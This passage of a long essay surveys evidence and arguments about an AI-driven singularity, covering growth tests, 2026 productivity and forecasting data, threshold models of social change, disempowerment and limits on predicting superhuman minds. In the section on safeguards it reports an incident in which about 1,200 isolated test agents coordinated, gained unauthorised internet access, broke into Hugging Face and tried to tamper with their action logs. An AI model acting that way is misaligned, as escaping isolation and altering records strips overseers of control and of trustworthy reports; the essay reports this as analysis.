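| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Failed | Test now in doubt |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Passed, but over 100 years away | Still rising |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside information technology | Failed | No regular data |

Most of the newer evidence comes from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The lab dropped three of the tests. It considers the fourth ambiguous, because in a fully automated economy each machine might produce so much that capital would fall relative to output. It added other measures, including interest rates and energy use, bringing the total to 12. In July 2026 it rated two of them as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence"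 overall.

Measures of inputs to production have moved more than measures of output. Both strong ratings went to shares of capital, while growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity were all rated neutral. The strong ratings also partly reflect the lab's method, which compares each series with its 2010 level. A slow rise that began long before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence, and both capital series were continuing old trends.

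Nordhaus expected growth to pass 20 percent when capital took about 80 percent of income. He measured capital's share rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to that level around 2100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the rest counts as capital's share, as Nordhaus assumed, the same trend would reach 80 percent in about 2096, only slightly earlier despite a decade of rapid progress in AI.

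Even the record low in labour's share may be weak evidence of an effect from AI. Haver Analytics notes that the official calculation includes taxes on production and imports in the total, so the recent surge in customs duties lowers labour's measured share even though none of that money goes to owners of capital. After correcting for this, it found no AI-driven fall up to early 2026.

These tests are better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at ruling out a later one. Nordhaus's dates assume that trends continue in a straight line, and people who expect a threshold reject that assumption.

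### Productivity, power and chips in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 8 December that output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6 percent, and a revision that large is a reason not to read much into one quarter. Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the whole year and has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That average is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, income per person was already growing by more than 4 percent a year at the start.

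Economists disagree about whether AI caused the improvement in productivity since the 2010s. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025. Brynjolfsson, who directs a lab at Stanford, thinks businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that the gains came from falling hours of work, as in the 2009 recession, whereas the boom of the 1990s came mainly from rising output. But hours would also fall if machines were replacing workers, so this doesn't rule out AI as a cause. In the third quarter of 2026, hours did not change, and the whole productivity gain came from higher output.

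One part of the economy is already growing explosively. In 2021 Davidson listed as an objection to his own argument that no sector was doing so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This weakens the objection, but a small industry can grow quickly by attracting money that customers would have spent elsewhere, while national output grows only if those customers produce more.

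Todd also found signs that computing power was scarce. The price of renting it, which used to fall by about 30 percent a year, rose by 30 percent in four months. He estimated that all the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The supply of artificial labour can't grow faster than the supply of chips unless software gets more work out of each chip.

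Electricity could be another constraint. An economy growing explosively through automation would probably need much more energy, even if its machines became more efficient. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that electricity generation was growing only slightly faster than its historical average, and total energy use at close to its average rate. Efficiency gains could meet part of the need. By Nordhaus's rough calculation, the energy needed for a computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s, but robots, steel and concrete have no comparable record of efficiency gains.

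### What economists forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest recent survey, which polled 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists and AI experts largely agreed about the technology, giving a 61 and 62 percent chance, respectively, of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. But the median economist expected the American economy to grow only 2.5 percent a year, about half a percentage point more than in most official and private forecasts.

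The economists also forecast growth under rapid AI progress, a scenario they gave a 14 percent chance. In that scenario, by 2030 AI runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives do, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median economist's growth forecasts for this scenario as 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. AI experts forecast 3.7 and 5.3 percent. The economists' 80 percent range for 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, far below explosive growth.

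These forecasts are easy to defend for 2030. Some economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others noted that energy and chips are in limited supply, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. The forecast for 2050 is harder to justify. Twenty years is long enough to build power plants and reorganise companies, so growth of 3.5 percent would require some lasting bottleneck in a world where robots can do nearly everything. A few economists mentioned war, political instability and ageing populations. Others noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent, but the scenario itself is also unprecedented.

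### What machines would have to do

Growth could exceed its historical range without becoming explosive. US growth has not averaged more than 3.5 percent a year over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. If AI took over all cognitive work within a decade and the displaced workers found equally productive jobs elsewhere, the weak-link arithmetic implies growth of about 6 percent a year, faster than in the boom after the Second World War. Growth would then fall back unless AI had also found ways to automate the remaining work. The assumption about displaced workers is generous, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

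Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that sustained acceleration would require the vast majority of weak links to disappear. The most important ones are in the physical work of making more machines: mining, generating power, manufacturing chips, building factories and repairing robots. As long as any of these steps needs people, the supply of people limits how fast the stock of machines can grow. People could keep teaching and nursing without interrupting the process of machines making more machines.

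The Stanford lab has a measure that comes close to tracking it. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making both the product and the machines used to produce it, without human labour. In electronics the share was flat or falling slightly in July 2026.

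Even if the loop closed, measured output might not explode. When σ is below 1, goods that machines make in huge quantities become so cheap that they make up little of total spending, and overall growth depends on whatever still needs human time. Coey (2025) argues that growth could therefore be modest even as large parts of the economy are radically transformed and living standards rise substantially. Factories could double their output every year while national income, dominated by the cost of care, teaching and other human services, grew by only a few percent.

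## How institutions and social life could change abruptly

Careers, elections and the balance of power between states could change radically even while national income grew by only a few percent a year. Steady technical improvement can also lead to abrupt social change, because people often wait to see what others do before they act. A society can therefore stay much the same for years and then change within months.

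### Small causes with large effects

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described the general case of abrupt change in an essay he read to a Cambridge discussion club in 1873. In an unstable system, a very small change now can make a large difference later, whereas in a stable system it makes only a small one. Maxwell called the places where such large differences arise singular points. His examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and a word that starts a war. In each case, a tiny push releases energy that is already there. No quantity becomes infinite at a singular point of this kind, and change doesn't have to speed up beforehand.

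In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled such jumps in human behaviour mathematically. He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

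If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

If F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than x, and r(t) is the share who have joined by round t, then

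r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried crowds whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. As he spread the thresholds more widely, the final number of rioters crept up to about 6 in 100. When the standard deviation passed about 12.2 points, it jumped to nearly 100.

The same formula shows how steady technical progress could have a sudden effect. Suppose each firm will hand a certain job to AI only once enough of its rivals have done so. The firms' thresholds for switching have a standard deviation of 12 points, and each year's improvement in AI lowers every threshold by one point.

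| Year | Average threshold | Firms that end up adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 24% | 100% |

The improvement in year 5 is no larger than the earlier ones. Even then, the cascade starts slowly, taking seven rounds to spread from 4 to 10 percent of firms, but only five more to reach nearly all of them. The numbers are invented, since nobody has measured firms' thresholds, but the example shows that adoption can jump without a jump in technology.

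Cascades can also fail for trivial reasons. If crowds of 100 form at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent of them contain no instigator. Another 14 percent have one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1, so more than half of the crowds produce at most one rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found, however, that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps and more predictable. Someone who acts on a whim can take the place of a missing rioter, so real cascades may depend less on chance than those in Granovetter's model.

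Granovetter adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used thresholds to explain how neighbourhoods become segregated. When a few families leave because too few neighbours of their own colour remain, they give others the same reason to leave. Schelling also wrote about critical mass, a term he borrowed from nuclear physics. One of his examples was a seminar that ends because too few people come.

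Suppose 10 people will attend a seminar whatever happens, and another 70 will come only if at least 40 people came the week before. If 39 people come one week, attendance falls to 10 and stays there, but if 40 come, it rises to 80 and stays there. A single snowstorm that kept attendance below 40 could therefore shrink the seminar from 80 people to 10, and attendance would not recover when the weather improved.

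This gives two ways to tell a threshold from a change that is just fast. Near a threshold, a small extra push has a large effect. In cases like the seminar, removing the push afterwards also doesn't restore the old state.

### Change faster than institutions can follow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do researchers' work would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running AI systems grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much work as it did the year before. This growth has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but if AI reached parity with human researchers and those trends held, total research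 effort would grow about 13-fold in the next year.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such a pace by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

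MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that advanced AI would speed up technological change but not people, election calendars, or the trial and error by which institutions learn. If everything sped up equally, history would run the same course in less time. They compare the mismatch to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

An institution can reach a threshold when cases arrive as fast as it can settle them. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases arrive at random and an office can settle 10 a year. If n cases arrive each year, the average case takes 1/(10 − n) years from arrival to decision. That is about ten weeks when 5 cases arrive, a year when 9 do and ten years when 9.9 do. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit. A regulator could therefore cope with faster change for years and then fall far behind after one more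 small increase in cases.

Real institutions have more options than this office. They can settle similar cases together, ignore minor ones, hire staff or use AI themselves. Chan and colleagues expect the outcome to differ by field. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. AI could also help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Slowing the adoption of AI would not remove this disadvantage for defenders, because attackers don't wait for approval to use it.

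### A small lead and the checks on power

Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. If two rivals both grow exponentially at 1 percent a year and one is a year behind, the leader stays about 1 percent ahead. If their growth is instead hyperbolic, starting at the same rate and becoming infinite in year 100, the same one-year lag puts the leader 2 percent ahead in year 50, 10 percent ahead in year 90 and twice as capable in year 99. About five weeks before year 100, the leader is 11 times as capable.

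Whether a lead in advanced AI is decisive depends on the kind of contest. A company that is twice as productive as its competitor may win only some of the competitor's customers. A country that is twice as strong as a nuclear power may gain nothing, because a few surviving missiles are enough to deter it. If better technology let it find and disable all of those missiles, its advantage would change abruptly from almost useless to overwhelming. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack the country before it had that ability.

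Within a country, courts, legislatures and competing companies may also be able to restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with secret access to the most advanced systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers. They also say this might not happen, because capabilities may spread quickly to rivals, AI may help defenders more than attackers, and systems may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before they are superhuman in general.

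AI systems may themselves escape the safeguards meant to control them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave security tests to roughly 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A safeguard that depends on isolation can fail all at once, because agents that find one way to communicate can share everything else they find.

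### Losing leverage

People influence institutions partly because those institutions need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need protects people more than voting or boycotts do. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. The same dependence has limited how much harm an ideology can do, since a movement that destroys its followers eventually has nobody to spread it, but machines could keep spreading it without them.

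Disempowerment could look like progress for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while machines make more of the decisions and control more of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, because AI systems put them to more profitable use. In the paper's simple model, machines take over tasks until none are left for people. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising wages would not prove that people are safe.

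Gradual loss of control could still involve a jump. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as non-linear, because small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. The public's leverage over a government can also disappear at a definite point, even if automation advances in small steps. Suppose a government needs 100,000 soldiers and police to stay in power against a hostile public, and 20,000 of them would obey any order. A general refusal by the other 80,000 would bring the government down until machines could replace all of them.

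Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers who may lose jobs to AI are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than they were. Jedlička thinks that the European Union's welfare systems and labour rules might absorb the shock better, while China's government could control both the technology and the public story about it. He therefore expects countries to take different paths, with reversals and open conflict.

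His objection makes a gradual loss of power seem less likely, but people could still react too late. Strikes and mass refusals work while employers and governments still need people. If most people notice the danger only after that need has gone, their protests will have less effect than earlier ones. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies growing rich from AI could spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion. Their paper is weaker on how likely all this is. A government can tax AI profits and share out the proceeds while voters still have power, and the paper doesn't estimate how often governments would fail to do so.

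### When each adopter forces the next

Competition could push people into changes that few of them want. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide. They also describe a loop that can start before AI can do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the skills for it, which makes the switch to AI more necessary later.

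A race of this kind is a cascade only if each decision depends on other people's. If AI halves a law firm's costs, the firm has reason to adopt it whatever its rivals do, and adoption follows the quality and price of the technology. A firm that would rather keep people in charge, but will adopt AI to avoid bankruptcy, has a threshold. So does a general who will leave targeting decisions to human officers until the enemy stops doing so. A common rule can limit this second kind of adoption, because reluctant adopters need only be confident that their rivals will hold back too. American screenwriters sought such protection in their 2023 strike.

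Expecting a technology can change society abruptly before the technology exists. Bank runs work in a similar way: depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and they can ruin a sound bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological singularity. For example, people who believe a threshold is near might stop AI development by law or revolt, and so prevent the threshold from being reached. The term separates the social break from the technological one, which most writers treat as a single event. Jedlička reserves it for reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protest or regulatory delay alone doesn't count. Because that test depends on a reaction's effects, it may be hard to tell at the time whether a social singularity has begun.

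### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made a detailed case against expecting such jumps. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as "normal" even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

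One account divides the path from an invention to its social effects into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Early users learn what the product is good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the hardest to predict because many people have to agree on a change. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

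Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to influence the outcome. An AI system that redesigns itself will not speed up a hospital's procurement or a court's calendar, because these limits lie outside the system. The argument does not require AI progress to slow down, since even free and simple improvements spread slowly. For almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, hardly any ChatGPT users chose them, until GPT-5 began to select them automatically.

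That example also shows how a delay can end. Once OpenAI changed a setting, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without millions of people first having to learn anything. Some obstacles to adoption are decisions that one company or official can change in a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the effects will be mild or easy to foresee. AI companions and the delusions that some users develop surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote. They point out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast the next five years of AI, was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. They recommend building resilience, the ability to absorb shocks nobody predicted, over trying to prevent every harm.

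Their position has since shifted a little. In 2025 they held that their view would survive even self-improving AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that it is the right way to think about AI "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. This brings them closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse on what to do, though not on how fast change will come.

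Everyday life in 2026 mostly supports them. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and notes that it has given most people few tangible new goods. Lambert, who writes about AI research, came to this view after a few weeks away from work, when he could easily have forgotten about AI. A talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describes people as taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

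Critics reply that AI, unlike electricity, can also do the adapting. The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the dispute depends on whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, and do it better. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings. The blogger has heard no good reason why this should fail for any particular task, including managing other AI systems. If AI can do everything better, the blogger argues, it follows almost by definition that no jobs will be left.

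That last step is too quick, because a machine may be able to do a job that the law reserves for a licensed person or that customers want a human to do. But the point about management is a good one. Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from old firms that had to reorganise their factories. A new firm staffed by AI from the start would have little to reorganise, and it could grow while older competitors were still deciding how to use AI. The limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then come mainly from licensing, physical construction and customers' habits.

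Slow diffusion is also compatible with a threshold. In the table of firms above, adoption is barely visible for four years and then jumps. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that technologies spread slowly on average, but an average does not show whether a particular institution is close to a tipping point.

### Young workers' jobs

If AI were about to disrupt employment suddenly, young people looking for their first jobs might notice it first, because firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Findings from 2026 differ on how much this has happened. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed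 occupations since late 2022, but found no fall in the total number of employees. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else caused at least part of the decline.

So far this looks like the slow, uneven adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The American gap is large enough to matter to the people affected, but it is limited to one age group in certain occupations.

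The decline could still lead to a threshold later. Training a beginner costs money, and the employer gets it back only if the beginner stays. When many firms train people, each loses some to its rivals and gains others. If half of them stop, the remaining firms lose more trained staff than they gain, so they have more reason to stop too. A profession could lose its whole apprenticeship system this way, and firms that wanted experienced staff ten years later would find too few. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and total headcounts would not reveal it in time.

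### A conference rewrites its rules

Conference submissions in computer science are a clearer case of abrupt change. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its public list for 2027 shows 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without steps to limit the number. Submissions to two other theory conferences rose by 50 and 66 percent. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

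The organisers explain that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems or why anyone studies them. They worried about the quality of submissions, speakers who could not answer basic questions, and the committee's capacity. The committee has 99 members, so 1,665 papers come to about 17 each, compared with 8 for 800 papers. The organisers wrote that beyond some number there would be "no way" to have meaningful discussions about the papers.

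STOC changed its rules before the November deadline. An author may submit at most five papers, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn. The final number of submissions may therefore be lower than 1,665.

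Both sides can find support in this case. The number of papers doubled within a year even though the conference had barely changed its procedures for the technology before then, so slow institutions didn't protect it from a fast increase. But the organisers debated, voted and introduced new rules within one annual cycle. A committee of 99 volunteers who share a profession can do this far more easily than a parliament. Nobody will know until next year whether the rules worked.

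Submissions doubled quickly, but they would presumably return to about 800 if AI disappeared. The more important change is that a paper is no longer good evidence that its author understands the problem. Conferences used to assume that anyone who had solved a hard problem understood it, because nobody could solve one without understanding it. They never had to test for understanding, much as, in Kulveit and colleagues' account, states never had to be told to value citizens whose labour they needed. Once AI could supply the proof, that assumption failed, and the organisers had to introduce an explicit test. Schools that set essays and employers who read application letters have relied on the same kind of assumption.

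### Which changes are thresholds

A century of inventions in a decade would be extremely fast, but it would not be a threshold, because a little more AI would bring a little more invention. The fall in young people's hiring and the flood of conference papers are not thresholds either, since they also grow gradually with AI.

The most plausible thresholds involve a fixed limit. An agency can handle only so much work, a nuclear deterrent works until the last missile is vulnerable, and a general strike works until machines can do enough of the strikers' work. Competition also creates a threshold when reluctant adopters are waiting for one another, but not when each would adopt the technology anyway. Losing the public's leverage is probably the most serious of these changes, because the public would no longer have the means to reverse it. It is also the furthest from anything observed in 2026,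 since armies, police forces and tax offices still need people. The nearest example of a failed safeguard in the evidence here is a conference that could no longer assume its authors understood their papers.

A Singularity would require abrupt change across human affairs, not just in one institution. Each institutional break would have to cause at least one more elsewhere, on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state are connected closely enough for this, since money buys political influence, which in turn protects money. But these connections can also contain a failure. A government can rescue a failing bank, and voters can remove a government that lets their wages collapse. Historians know of cases in which one failure spread through a whole society and many more in which it did not, and nobody has measured which is more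 likely when AI causes the first failure. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the average speed of change for another twenty years, even if particular professions, agencies or armies change suddenly.

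## Whether anything can be known about life beyond the threshold

Some believers in the Singularity hold that nobody can know in advance what kind of world would follow it. The strong form of this claim is that a mind cannot foresee what a greater mind will do, so once greater minds were shaping events, we could not predict the future even with more data or better forecasting methods.

### The wall and the horizon

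The claim grew out of a practical problem for novelists. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable quite soon, and even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings no human could portray. Novelists reach this limit sooner than people forecasting, for example, energy use, because a plot needs believable characters.

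Vinge explained the wall by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a person but much faster, so people can roughly imagine what it might do. A strongly superhuman mind is different in kind from a human one. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought people should base their guesses about the world after the Singularity on the strong kind.

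Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves could play those moves themselves, and would then be as good at chess as the machine.

Vinge's comparison with a black hole suggests a similar barrier. Objects can fall through a black hole's event horizon, but according to classical physics no signal from inside can get back out. The comparison supports the strong claim less well than it seems to, because physicists have a theory of what happens to someone who crosses the horizon, even though nobody could return to confirm it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, argues on these grounds that we can make meaningful statements about the world after the Singularity, even if seeing past it is difficult. Unlike observers who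 stay outside a black hole, people who live long enough will also find out what comes next.

Vinge, however, used "singularity" to mean a place where an old model fails, and the right response is to look for a better one. Physicists did this when their older equations produced singularities. As Hut of the Institute for Advanced Study recounts, they spent a few decades building quantum theory, which gave a more accurate description without singularities.

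### Limits that need no superintelligence

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, even without superhuman minds. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover. A forecaster who could state a theory that scientists will find in 2040 would have discovered it already. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as human scientists, which implies that a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

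If Popper was right, this limit on prediction has always existed, and AI could only bring it closer by making discoveries come faster. But his argument still allows many predictions. He accepted forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, like those economists make. People can also predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. For decades, engineers used Moore's law to predict roughly how many transistors a future chip would hold, though nobody in 1971 could have described most of the techniques that made those chips possible.

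Some limits on prediction come from physics. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, from the research group AI Impacts, calculates how fast errors grow as a ball bounces between round disks. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces. A superhuman mind would face the same difficulty, because measuring the ball's position five times more precisely would let it predict only one more bounce. It is still easy to predict that the ball will eventually roll to the bottom of the table.

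### Predicting the winner without the moves

The distinction between steps and outcomes also answers the argument about Deep Blue. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. An ordinary player can't predict either man's next move, and would make the same guess for both, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city may not know which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn at each junction, but can be confident of arriving if they know that the friend wants to get there and knows the way.

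The LessWrong page *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as another mind gets more intelligent, we become less sure of its exact actions and surer of their final result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this to people who build such systems. A programmer who wants a chess program to play better than any human must give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Similarly, an AI that designs its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive or do.

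But chess makes prediction unusually easy. The rules determine what Kasparov wants, his opponent is weaker, and nothing outside the board matters. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game but knows that it won't knock over the board. A superintelligence acting in the real world might have no such limit, and its aims might be unknown. If two equally capable systems had opposed aims, a human observer couldn't predict the moves or the winner.

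### Values, physical limits and economics

In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom made the practical objection that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to influence the outcome. This counts against anyone who accepts the strong claim and still tries to make the Singularity go well. It does not refute the claim, since trying to influence the outcome could be hopeless.

Bostrom's other arguments address whether the claim is true. He argued that people will build the first superintelligence, so they may be able to influence its values, and that it would have the technology to reshape the world to fit those values. He suggested listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when someone builds it. Each would correspond to an end state that the world would move towards. He called this the track hypothesis, because once history was on one of the tracks, it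 would run towards a fixed destination.

He recognised that even if we knew what a superintelligence wanted, we might struggle to picture the result. If it wanted as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would produce the most. A larger problem is his assumption that the system would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their isolated tests did something their builders had tried to prevent, so mistakes are a real possibility. If the values could be almost anything, the list of possible futures becomes too long to be much use.

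Physical limits hold whatever the values are. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the same exchange that a prediction only has to make some futures more likely than others, without being certain. For example, the evidence before the 1996 American presidential election made it very likely that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. Nielsen then listed things that even a dominant AI probably could not do. Relativity gives strong reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, which physicists realised only in 1982, though the theory they needed dated from the 1920s. Mathematicians have also proved that an ordinary computer cannot efficiently solve some problems, such as working out the output of an enormous circuit from a very short description of it.

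These limits rule out some futures, but we can infer little from them about how anyone would live. Hanson tries to predict more by assuming that a particular technology has arrived and using ordinary economics to work out how supply and demand would respond. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the technology is brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain. Suppose an emulated engineer costs a dollar an hour to run and earns 20 dollars. Making another copy is then very profitable, so competing owners will keep making copies until the wage falls to roughly a dollar. Hanson can reach this conclusion without knowing what the engineers are thinking about.

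Hanson's forecast about wages is conditional, the kind Popper allowed, and its conditions could easily not hold. A law might restrict copying, or one owner might control all the copies and keep their wages high by making few. Hanson's more detailed forecasts rely on brain emulations behaving like people, so they are less relevant now that language models have arrived first. The wage forecast depends only on competition and cheap copies, so it could apply to other kinds of AI.

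### Goldfish, butterflies and Vinge's reply

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought this ignored the most important difference, which is that people can think abstractly, while goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to. Our sciences of mind and computation already describe many possible minds quite unlike our own. Understanding a superior mind might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. He expected our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

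Another participant, Damien Sullivan, argued that a person with enough time and memory could follow any reasoning, much as a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one. This may be true in principle, but someone who checked one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow an argument with a million billion steps.

Hal Finney, a programmer, made a more modest case on the mailing list. Butterflies don't understand people, he argued, but their instinct to avoid large animals works fairly well on us. People might similarly be able to predict the few aspects of superhuman behaviour that they most need to know about. His example also suggests how such knowledge could fail, because that instinct doesn't protect butterflies from pesticides or from a farmer's decision to plough up their meadow.

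In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, partly because of an analogy between superhuman minds and distributed computer systems. But over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman creature might have a conscious self hardly deeper than a person's, while unconscious processes coordinated vast amounts of information for it. It would then seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge also enjoyed speculating about such minds, and thought doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

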